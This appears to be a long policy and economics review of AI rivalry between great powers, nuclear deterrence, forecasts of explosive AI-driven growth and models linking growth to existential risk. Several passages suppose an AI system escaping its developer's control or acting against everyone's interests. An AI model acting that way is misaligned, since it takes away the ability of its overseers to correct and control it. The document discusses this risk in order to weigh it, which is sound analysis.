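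Mueller points out that governments act on what they believe about AI, true or not. A state might attack because it wrongly thinks its rival is about to become unbeatable. It might also see no need to attack. China's leaders, for instance, might prefer to let American companies reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, and then copy it. Sabotage would hinder this plan, while spying would help it. Mueller also doubts that AGI will appear before the 2030s and expects it to take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces, which would give governments some time to adjust.

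### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon himself thinks AI will not give any country the power to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. To do that safely, a country would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. His chapter gives several reasons to think even very capable AI could do neither.

A first strike would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a full rehearsal, and even an attacker with excellent software would depend on ordinary equipment to carry them out. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the whole plan would succeed only 37% of the time.

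The defender could also use decoys or cut its launch systems off from outside networks. It could move submarines into large lakes, where an enemy's navy could not follow them. If missile defences improved, it could smuggle bombs into the rival's cities instead. Russia has already developed a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

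Fearon uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons protect a country. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a war between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Now it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. If so, a country still could not conquer a nuclear power even if AI made its economy grow explosively.

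This is a good reply to the fear that second place in AI means subjugation. Officials who accepted this reply would have less reason to attack a rival or take safety risks to keep up. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, because superintelligence might find ways to defeat a nuclear deterrent that people cannot imagine. They compare people speculating about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a reason for humility, but it does not show that such methods exist.

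Fearon also concedes several dangers. Countries that feared for their deterrents might build more weapons or adopt riskier procedures. AI could help China disable American forces in the first days of a war over Taiwan. His argument about conquest does not rule this out, because it does not apply to territory that matters less to a nuclear power than its own survival. He thinks the larger threat is that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, which the United States and China share an interest in preventing. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act against everyone's interests, so someone who mainly fears loss of control can accept his argument about deterrence and still want to end the race.

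### Growth and AI as forces for peace

Growth could reduce the danger of war by making conflicts over scarcity less common and by encouraging countries to become freer. Trade can help too, because a country loses more by fighting its customers and suppliers. A donor who believes this could fund growth partly to prevent war.

It matters which country grows, though. Equal growth in two rivals leaves their chances of winning about the same, while faster growth in one of them creates the commitment problem in Fearon's example. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a leading one, and 12 ended in war. Most other studies find a weaker link between rising powers and war, and the result depends on which cases researchers include. Richer countries can also afford more weapons.

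Rendall and colleagues mention that AI itself could monitor arms control agreements and correct some of the misjudgements that lead to war. It might also let countries make promises they cannot break. That would directly solve the problem in Fearon's example, because A could trust B to keep a deal that gave A 50. Nobody has built such a system, and each government would have to be sure that the other could not tamper with it.

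Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when each side can only guess what the other has. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer, she suggests in her chapter of the RAND collection. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that competition is already making companies cut corners.

### Whether to work on the particular dangers first

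The fourth premise is harder to defend than it looks. Clare estimates that about 13,000 people in the American government, think tanks and universities work on preventing or limiting great-power war, and that including other countries could double or triple the number. 80,000 Hours had earlier estimated that only about 400 people worked on existential risks from advanced AI. Only the overlap between great-power conflict and AI is therefore neglected, rather than great-power conflict as a whole, and Clare says that people who understand both are badly needed.

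He also admits that it is often unclear what they should recommend. Researchers in international relations still disagree about when threats deter an opponent and whether trade makes countries more peaceful. Nuclear arsenals may have made great-power wars less likely while making smaller wars more likely. Someone who gains influence over foreign policy could easily push it in the wrong direction.

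For these reasons Clare thinks most people should work on a particular danger, such as AI or engineered pandemics, instead of on great-power relations in general. He guesses that reducing the chance of conflict is at least ten times as hard as reducing one specific risk by the same amount, but that it would help with about five dangers at once. Work on a specific risk therefore achieves about twice as much, unless someone is two or three times better suited to foreign policy. He calls this a very rough calculation. If reducing conflict were only three times as hard, work on great-power relations would achieve more.

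The factor of five also assumes that the dangers are equally large, although many people who care about the long-run future think AI is by far the largest. Suppose AI carries a 10% existential risk this century, as Ord estimates, and rivalry between great powers is responsible for a fifth of it. Reducing the rivalry by a tenth would then lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points. Technical research would achieve the same reduction if it cut the total risk from AI by 2%, from 10% to 9.8%. A donor who prefers work on rivalry therefore has to think that reducing rivalry by a tenth is easier than cutting AI risk by 2% through technical research.

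Technical safety work and diplomacy are each unlikely to succeed alone. A reliable method for controlling AI does little good if a government in a hurry decides not to use it, and engineers would still need to work out how to make a system safe after a friendly agreement between Washington and Beijing. The case is therefore stronger for projects that combine the two, such as training people who know both AI and China, or holding meetings where experts from the two countries discuss safety. It is much weaker for general efforts to improve relations between great powers, because thousands of people already work on them and a donor would find it hard to tell whether the money had made a difference.

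## How soon and how much AI could speed up growth

Work on AI rivalry is most urgent if very capable AI arrives within the next decade or two, and the case against ordinary growth work depends on the same forecast. Some researchers think AI could make world output grow by 30% a year or more, which they call explosive growth. Others expect an effect so small that it would be hard to find in the statistics.

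### Why growth could accelerate

Ideas, unlike most things an economy uses, don't run out. Any number of programmers can use the Python language at once, whereas every extra tenant in an office building leaves less room for the others. That is why output in Roodman's example more than doubled when the economy doubled its workers, machines, skills and technology together. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the economist Clancy and the AI researcher Besiroglu agree that the standard models work this way. Clancy doubts that AI will bring explosive growth, while Besiroglu thinks it probably would.

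Growth has still been steady in modern times, probably because ideas get harder to find and the number of researchers grows slowly. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, technology settles at a growth rate of

λ × (growth in the number of researchers) / β,

where λ measures how much extra researchers add and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ = 1, β = 2 and 4% more researchers every year, technology improves by 2% a year. The number of human researchers cannot keep growing that fast.

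The number of workers limits how much extra machines can raise output. In a common textbook formula, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26%, because each worker can use only so many. AI that could do everything a worker does would remove this limit, since a company could then buy more labour just as it buys more machines.

Suppose that $100 of such machines produces $50 of output a year, and that the economy spends 30% of its output on more machines. The stock then grows by $15, or 15% a year, if we ignore wear and tear. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, the same $100 yields $100 of output and the stock grows by 30% a year, so growth speeds up whenever technology improves. Technology also improves faster because some of the machines do research. If the number of AI researchers grows by 15% a year, the formula above eventually gives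 technological progress of 7.5% a year, enough to double productivity in less than ten years.

### What the remaining steps allow

The example assumes that AI can do everything. Suppose instead that 80% of the work in production becomes free and instant, while the other 20% stays as it is. Even if all the workers move to the remaining steps, output can rise at most fivefold, because 1/0.2 = 5. If that rise took ten years, growth would still average about 17% a year, but afterwards it would fall back to the pace at which the last 20% improves.

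The table gives the same calculation for other shares, as extra growth on top of whatever would have happened anyway.

| Share of the work that becomes free | Largest possible rise in output | Extra growth if it takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7% a year | 2% a year |
| 80% | 5 times | 17% a year | 6% a year |
| 95% | 20 times | 35% a year | 11% a year |
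| 99% | 100 times | 58% a year | 17% a year |

So bottlenecks don't rule out a period of very fast growth, but growing 30% a year for a decade would require AI to take over almost all work in that time. The speed of automation matters as much as how far it goes. Clancy points out that we have been automating work for over a century, from dock work to hand calculation, and American growth has stayed near 2%. In his version of the model, machines take over 1% of tasks each year, which frees 1% of workers for the remaining tasks. But innovation also gets 1% harder each year, so growth stays the same.

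Besiroglu replies that AI could automate many tasks at once, with fewer costly changes to factories and offices than earlier machines needed. He also doubts that the ceiling is as low as the table shows. He thinks output could rise tenfold or even a hundredfold with 25% of tasks still beyond AI, while the calculation above allows only a fourfold rise.

They disagree here about how well more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. If every step is strictly necessary, the ceiling holds. In another common formula, people always spend the same share of their income on each task, however cheap it becomes. A thousandfold increase in the labour available for 75% of tasks would then multiply output by about 180.

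Farming suggests the truth is closer to the strict version. Its productivity has risen enormously, but its share of the American economy has fallen from about half to a couple of percent, because people did not want to spend as much on food once it became cheap. The economist Benjamin Jones used this example in his review of Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, which argued that growth of 30% a year was a serious possibility this century. Jones thought it very unlikely. He wrote that self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster, and that an AI's new theory of physics might go untested for years until somebody built the experiment.

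Benjamin Jones also objected to Davidson's use of history. Davidson reasoned that if growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it might do so again. Jones replied that if ancient growth was 0.03%, the same reasoning would make 300% growth look possible. He said we know only that growth once rose by about three percentage points. He added that 25 years of 30% growth would make people roughly a thousand times richer (more precisely, about 700 times), while Americans today have only about 100 times the income at which people starve.

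Davidson conceded that the ratio was sensitive to the starting point, but thought that an economist in 1600 could have used the same objection to dismiss 3% growth. He also suggested a way for output to rise a hundredfold without new kinds of goods. Average world income is about $10,000 a year, and some people already consume $1 million worth of goods and services a year. If AI let everyone live like them within 18 years, growth would have averaged about 30% a year. This is a good answer to the claim that we cannot imagine such growth, but it does not show how everyone would get the houses and land that rich people have.

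### Estimates from tasks

Another method starts from the jobs AI can already do. Economists estimate the share of tasks AI will affect, the savings on each, and the share of total costs those savings apply to, then multiply the three. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu used this method in 2024 to argue that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital). According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), he estimated that AI would raise American output by a total of 0.93–1.16% over ten years, or 1.40–1.56% with a large investment boom.

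*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets a far larger result from a similar method. Its experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task takes by 8%. Projecting this forward gives an average productivity gain of 175% on the tasks AI affects, and the calculation is then

19.9% of tasks × 175.1% × 57% of costs ≈ 20% over ten years.

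That is about 1.8% a year, which would nearly double American growth. It is higher than Acemoglu's estimate largely because it assumes that AI saves more on each task. Acemoglu was estimating what he considered realistic near-term adoption, and much better models have appeared since. But the larger figure may be too high, because saving time in an experiment is easier than reorganising a company to use that time. Other estimates fall in between. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, of 0.4–1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year in countries where AI affects many jobs.

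None of these figures comes close to explosive growth, but the method could hardly produce such a figure. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* assumes that the list of tasks in the economy stays the same, and it does not model AI speeding up technological progress, which the argument for explosive growth relies on.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI

AI has improved very quickly since Acemoglu made his estimate. One measure is the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and around 12 hours in 2026, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). This is strong evidence that AI has become more capable, especially in software. It is weaker evidence about most jobs, where success is harder to define and failing half the time would be unacceptable.

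Faster progress in AI could also feed on itself if better models do more of the research that produces the next ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

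1. In recent years companies have tripled their research effort annually, and the efficiency of their algorithms has also tripled. A given increase in effort therefore seems to produce an equal increase in efficiency.
2. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort in turn, which works out at about 15% for each point.

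The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, which would be a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain over those 16 points.

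The gap may be larger than this, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research also needs computing power and data. But the gap may also be closing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The paper's calibration is "very loose", according to a note by two of its authors published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

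Even a self-sustaining loop might not speed up the economy, because AI may become very good at work that computers can check, such as mathematics and programming, but improve much more slowly at other work, such as running a hospital. Bottlenecks could also stall the loop. If training a model needs two processes that cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about the link to the wider economy. In their simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output still becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. Real output cannot become infinite, but the result suggests that small amounts of automation in many fields can reinforce each other.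 The two papers can both be right, because the simulation begins with software research already fully automated, whereas Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close we are to that kind of feedback.

### What has reached the economy

So far the effects are much smaller outside the AI companies. Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But the amount of useful software may not have grown as much, and programming is only a small part of the economy.

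Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They may not notice small gains, but they would probably have noticed large ones.

American output per hour of work rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone, but quarterly figures vary a lot, and the bureau had just revised the second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%. The longer trend is more informative. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity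 rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

AI could account for some of this improvement, but the period began three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and includes the disruption of the pandemic. The figures also don't rule out a large effect later. If a technology initially added 0.1 percentage points to growth and that contribution doubled every year, it would add 0.8 points after three years and 6.4 points after six.

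### Forecasts of different things

Since the data cannot settle the question, several groups have asked experts to forecast. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI or AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The median person in every group expected total American output to grow by about 2.5% a year, which means output per person would grow a little more slowly.

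They also asked what would happen if AI progress was "rapid". In this scenario, by 2030 AI does years of research in months or days, surpasses all freelance programmers, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as people can. The economists gave it a 14% chance. Their median forecast for growth in this scenario was only 3.5% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), gives their 80% range for growth in 2050 as 1% to 7%.

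Economists expect surprisingly little growth from machines that could do almost everything. They cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, the time needed to build power plants, and ageing populations. The scenario also describes what AI can do, not how widely companies use it. These are good reasons to expect delays, but they explain less clearly why growth should still be 3.5% in 2050, 20 years after robots in the scenario learned to build and run factories. The survey found that experts disagree more about the effects of very capable AI than about how soon it will arrive, so evidence of faster progress than expected would not by itself bring their views much closer together.

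The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects very capable systems much sooner. It defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's next update moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. A company could reach this point while most other firms were still working out how to use AI.

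The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that another of its panels gives a median date of 2050 for AGI. That panel was asked when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100. People could easily disagree about that for years after software engineers had lost their jobs, so someone might accept the 2028 date for coding, the 2050 date for AGI and the economists' 3.5% growth without contradicting themselves.

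### What interest rates can tell us

Interest rates offer another kind of forecast. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or dead, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (rates minus inflation) would be much higher if investors expected AI to bring either 30% growth or human extinction.

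The simplest version of the theory is

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth in consumption + yearly risk of death,

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. There is some evidence for the link with growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher rates on inflation-linked bonds have tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the periods overlap, so there are fewer independent cases than the charts suggest, but they find a similar link in surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries.

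The test is less sensitive than it might seem. The table shows the interest rate that a bond with a single payment in ten years should pay if investors think there is some chance of 30% growth for the last five of those years, or of extinction before the bond pays out. The calculation uses γ = 1, impatience of 1% a year and ordinary growth of 2%.

| Chance that investors give it | Rate if they expect a boom | Rate if they expect extinction |
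|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 10.4% |

If investors were fairly sure of explosive growth, it would be easy to tell, but if they saw only a 10% chance of it, interest rates would rise by less than one percentage point. Government borrowing, central banks or the cost of building data centres could easily have an effect of that size. Stock prices are even harder to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

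Ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds paid about 2% above inflation in 2025, up from around −1% in late 2021. Most of the rise came in 2022, when central banks were fighting inflation and before ChatGPT appeared. Rates near 2% suggest that investors thought explosive growth or extinction was unlikely within ten years, though they may have seen a small chance of either. Investors could be wrong. Few of them have studied AI closely, and those who expect extinction have little incentive to bet on it because they would have little time to spend the profits.

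### The next ten years

The United States seems most likely to grow 2–4% a year in the decade to 2036, with AI contributing anything from a few tenths of a percentage point to almost two points. The lower end of AI's contribution would require it to keep affecting most companies almost as little as it does now, which seems pessimistic given how fast the models are improving. The upper end roughly matches the optimistic estimate from task-level experiments.

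Explosive growth in that time is much less likely, but still too likely to ignore. Clancy gives it a 10–20% chance if AI can do most or all human tasks, and Besiroglu gives it 65%. If there is a 30% chance that such AI arrives by the early 2030s, the chance of explosive growth is between 3% and about 20%. Their estimates had no ten-year deadline, and new factories and power plants take years to build, so 5–10% by 2036 seems reasonable. For a donor comparing growth projects, this is much closer to the earlier example with a 10% chance of fast AI growth than to the one with 80%.

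A higher figure would make sense if evidence showed that each new point on the capabilities index was raising research productivity by 15% or more, if most executives reported that AI had made their firms more productive, or if robots were spreading quickly through factories.

AI could be dangerous even if explosive growth is unlikely. A system could help someone design a weapon, or escape its developer's control, while most companies were still deciding how to use it. The Automated Coder that Kokotajlo expects around 2028 might barely affect growth that year, but it could greatly shorten the time left to make its successors safe.

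## Whether faster growth makes catastrophe more or less likely

If AI could become dangerous years before it makes most people richer, a donor who pays for growth has to ask whether growth adds to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run. Many people assume the opposite, because growth comes from new technology and some new technology can kill. Aschenbrenner, posting as leopold (2019), announced a first draft of the argument in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, and he and Trammell published new versions in December 2024 and December 2025.

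Their argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of danger. State risk lasts as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals, for example, could destroy us in any year they exist, whether or not anyone invents anything new. Transition risk, such as the risk that an experiment goes wrong, comes from developing a new technology and ends once the technology is established.

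### Less time at each dangerous level

Suppose there is only state risk, and the world has to pass through five levels of technology before it becomes safe. The yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.1% at the first level, then 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1%. If each level lasts 20 years, the yearly risks add up to 20 × 0.9% = 18%, and the chance of survival is exp(−0.18), or about 84%. If technology advances twice as fast, each level lasts ten years, the total halves to 9%, and the chance of survival rises to about 91%.

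People living through the faster path might well think it a mistake. After 30 years they would have faced a cumulative risk of 6%, compared with 4% on the slower path, because they would already have passed through the most dangerous level. The benefit comes later, when they are safe while people on the slower path are still in danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner express this by adding up risk over levels of technology instead of over years:

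cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

where A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level and dA/dt is the speed at which technology advances. A higher speed means less time at each level, so it lowers the total whenever the total is finite.

If technology never becomes safe enough, the total risk over time is infinite and catastrophe is certain eventually. A one-off speed-up then can't reduce the chance of long-run survival, which is already zero, but it can bring the catastrophe forward. At a constant risk of 0.01% a year, humanity would last 10,000 years on average, and at 1% a year, 100 years. Someone who plans for the next 700 years, as Cowen does, would have a strong reason to stay at the lower level of risk.

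The result also requires the gain to last. A boom that brings dangerous technology into use for a few years and then fades adds risk without getting society through the dangerous period. Permanent stagnation is worst, because the hazard rate never falls. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, a Works in Progress article, Aschenbrenner warns that a society that stopped growing now would be stuck at today's level of risk until a nuclear war or an environmental disaster ended it.

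### When richer societies pay for safety

So far nothing in the model gives us a reason to expect later technology to be safer. If technology has made the world more dangerous up to now, speeding it up would be an act of "blind hope", as Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit. They therefore add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the risk:

C = A × x

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here C is consumption, A is the most that technology allows people to consume, and x is the share of A that the government lets them consume. With x = 1 there are no precautions. A lower x could mean banning a risky product or paying for a system that detects new diseases. The number α measures how quickly new technology raises the risk, β measures how strongly precautions lower it, and δ̄ is a constant.

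The table shows what a society can do when its technology doubles, with α = 1 and β = 2.

| Share consumed | Consumption compared with before | Hazard rate compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 1.4 times | about the same |
| 50% | the same | half |

Society can double both its wealth and its risk, halve its risk without getting richer, or choose something in between. It can use its new wealth to reduce risk only because β is larger than α. Otherwise, it would be no safer than before even if it spent all that new wealth on precautions.

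A poor society will probably choose extra consumption over safety, because people need it badly and the future they are risking is not yet very comfortable. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up a larger share of what they could consume for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises at first and later falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have found something similar in models of pollution.

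Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, around when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard rate today is about 0.1%. The hazard rate rises until about 2049 and then falls, and the chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. In the long run the hazard rate drops by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes some 170 years to halve, and more than 90% of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak.

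They also calculate that if technology jumped ahead by ten years today, a permanent gain of about 22%, the chance of survival would rise by only 0.7 percentage points. A one-year jump, equivalent to making the world permanently 2% richer, would lower cumulative risk by about 0.1 percentage points. Cutting today's hazard rate by a tenth for the next ten years would do slightly more. So even if the model is right, a donor who cares mainly about survival should pay for growth only if permanently adding 2% to world output is easier than directly reducing the risk by a tenth for a decade.

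In the model, humanity can survive only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. With γ = 1.5, the value in the simulation, each doubling adds about 70% as much as the one before. If γ is 1 or less, people value extra consumption too much to ever give up enough of it, so catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several studies that support a value above 1.

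Growth also has to stay fast. In the simulation, each doubling of technology reduces the hazard rate by only 13% in the long run. If technology grew linearly, or even with the fourth power of time, instead of exponentially, the hazard rate would fall too slowly for humanity to survive.

### Dangers that come from the invention itself

This model suits nuclear weapons better than AI. Much of the danger from superintelligence may be a transition risk, one that comes when someone first builds it. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that destroys whoever discovers it. If humanity has ten draws ahead, each with a 1% chance of disaster, it has about a 90% chance of surviving them all, whether they take a century or a decade.

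Speed could still matter if hurrying makes each draw more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly risk rise with the speed of progress to the power ζ, so that without any precautions

total transition risk is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1).

With ζ = 1, speed doesn't change the total risk. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years, so the total risk doubles. With ζ = 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total risk by about 30%.

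Adding a government that takes precautions to the model makes speeding up safer than this suggests. A speed-up then lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the simulation. A donor might reasonably be wary of such a generous limit if it were the only support for speed, and the paper gives two reasons for caution. The limit applies only once society has started spending money on safety, which doesn't happen until about 2049 in the simulation. The model also assumes that one precaution protects against every experiment under way. That is plausible for testing waste water for new diseases, but not for safety equipment, which each laboratory needs for itself.

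In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask instead which growth rate minimizes total risk. They conclude that this rate is usually above zero and "may easily be high". Below it, getting richer does not conflict with surviving. According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the paper, the safest rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

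An example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that at today's speed state risk and transition risk add up to 20 percentage points over all future time, and that ζ = 2. State risk is inversely proportional to speed, while transition risk is directly proportional to it.

| Speed of progress | Total if state risk is 16 and transition risk 4 | Total if state risk is 4 and transition risk 16 |
|---|---|---|
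| A quarter of today's | 65 | 20 |
| Half of today's | 34 | 16 |
| Today's | 20 | 20 |
| Twice today's | 16 | 34 |
| Four times today's | 20 | 65 |

We should go twice as fast in the middle column and half as fast in the last. Both fit the paper's result that the safest rate is above zero. 2PM's conclusion from the paper, that people should outrun risk instead of waiting, follows only if we know that most of the danger is state risk. People who think AI is by far the largest danger have reason to believe the opposite.

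### When safety cannot be hurried

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result. Suppose technology makes the world more dangerous, while some separate set of policies and tools makes it safer on a fixed calendar, no matter how fast technology moves. The hazard rate is

δ = A × x, with x = 1/(1 + t)²,

where t is the number of years from now. If A grows with the square root of time, safety improves faster than danger grows, and the total risk is finite. If somebody speeds up A so that it grows with time to the power 1.5, the total becomes infinite and survival is impossible.

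Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1% a year on both paths. On the slow path, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving forever. On the fast path, it has a 54% chance of surviving 1,000 years and a 14% chance of surviving 10,000, and the chance keeps falling towards zero.

This matters for AI because some protections seem to need time as well as money. Two governments may need years of inspections before they trust each other, and a court can't settle how the law applies to an AI system until somebody brings a case. Other protections, such as vaccines and better software security, improve with technology and would arrive sooner if everything sped up. The more a donor thinks safety depends on protections that need time, the less reassuring the main result is.

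Thorstad raised a different objection to the early draft. According to Harris, he considers the draft the best argument that today's dangers will pass, but thinks it wrongly makes risk depend on how much people consume. The most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, in which case consuming less might not help much, because a published recipe for a virus is just as dangerous in a society that consumes less.

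Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers this objection, because risk in it depends directly on technology. That answers the objection as stated, but the model's conclusion still depends on precautions being powerful enough to offset new dangers (β must be larger than α). Nobody has measured either number, and both could change as new technologies arrive. Precautions might be weak against early AI and very strong later, when reliable AI systems can help enforce them. In that case, we could learn little about the next few decades from data on the past few.

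### What rivalry does to the model

In a comment quoted under leopold's post, Carl Shulman makes a more basic objection, that the model treats safety policy as if the whole world made one rational decision about how much danger to accept, which assumes away nearly all of the problem. Such a world would have no nuclear weapons, because nobody would spend money on threatening themselves. It would also have prepared for a coronavirus pandemic after the SARS outbreak.

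A government that pays for safety bears the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to people in other countries. Governments also build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and they can fear this however rich they are. Shulman thinks countries could be both rich and very safe if they solved these problems, but that getting richer won't reduce the risk much if they don't.

We can estimate roughly how much this matters by changing the simulation to a world of 25 countries, each with about 4% of the world's people, like the United States. If each country counted only the harm to its own citizens when deciding what to spend on safety, it would value preventing a global catastrophe at a twenty-fifth of what prevention is worth to the whole world. Serious precautions would begin more than a century later than in the original simulation, and the chance of long-run survival would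 fall from 65% to a few percent at most.

However, this doesn't show that slower growth would be safer. Even in the selfish version, faster growth means the world spends less time at each dangerous level. Rivalry makes the outlook much worse, but faster growth still reduces the risk unless it makes rivals more aggressive or speeds up technology without also helping trust between them grow faster. I'd tell a donor who accepts Shulman's point that cooperation is the most valuable thing to buy, and that faster growth is a poor substitute for it.

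AI could also prevent growth from eventually making the world safer. Growiec and Prettner note that richer societies will protect themselves only if they realise that growth is making extinction more likely. If very capable AI locks in the world's values before they realise this, they may never take precautions. The simulation's risk doesn't start to fall until about 2049, and many AI researchers expect systems that outperform people at nearly everything by around then. The long safe period that justifies the early danger might therefore come too late to help.

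### Whether slower growth gives AI safety more time

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that slower economic growth would improve the odds of a safe outcome. His argument, as riceissa summarised it in a comment under leopold's post, is that a richer world has more people and more computers, and that both help unsafe AI more than safe AI. The work of building unsafe AI is easier to split among many people than the work of making AI safe, and unsafe AI gains more from extra computing power.

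Suppose that building an unsafe system takes 1,000 person-years of work that any number of people can share. Making it safe takes 20 one-year steps, each of which depends on the one before. With 50 people, both jobs take 20 years. With 100 people, the unsafe system is ready after 10 years, but no one knows how to control it for another 10. With 200 people, that gap grows to 15 years.

In the same discussion, riceissa cites a related argument from Wei Dai that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and currently gets less effort, so slower growth would leave more time to catch up. Alex HT, another commenter, replied that safety depends on the resources people spend on it, and that extra time does little for a society too poor or reckless to use it. This objection is fair for a world that ignores the problem, but it is weaker now that companies and governments employ people to work on it.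 Safety researchers could make use of a few more years even if their budgets stayed the same.

The stronger reply to Yudkowsky is that ordinary growth hardly affects when AI arrives. AI companies have recently tripled their research effort every year. If a reform made the economy 1% larger, and AI budgets grew by the same 1%, AI would arrive about three days sooner. The rest of the economy would be about six months ahead of where it would otherwise be. A zoning reform or a better trade policy might therefore help slightly, because AI would arrive at almost the same time in a slightly richer society. His argument is much more convincing as a reason not to pay for faster AI.

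The benefit of slowing AI depends partly on how dangerous the world already is. riceissa suggested that stopping growth might remove most of the risk that Ord expects this century. Trammell answered that most of that risk comes from technology not yet developed, so it isn't part of today's hazard. For the sake of argument, he put the present hazard at 1% a century. He guessed that most of it comes from existing dangers such as nuclear weapons, so stopping growth might reduce it only to 0.8%.

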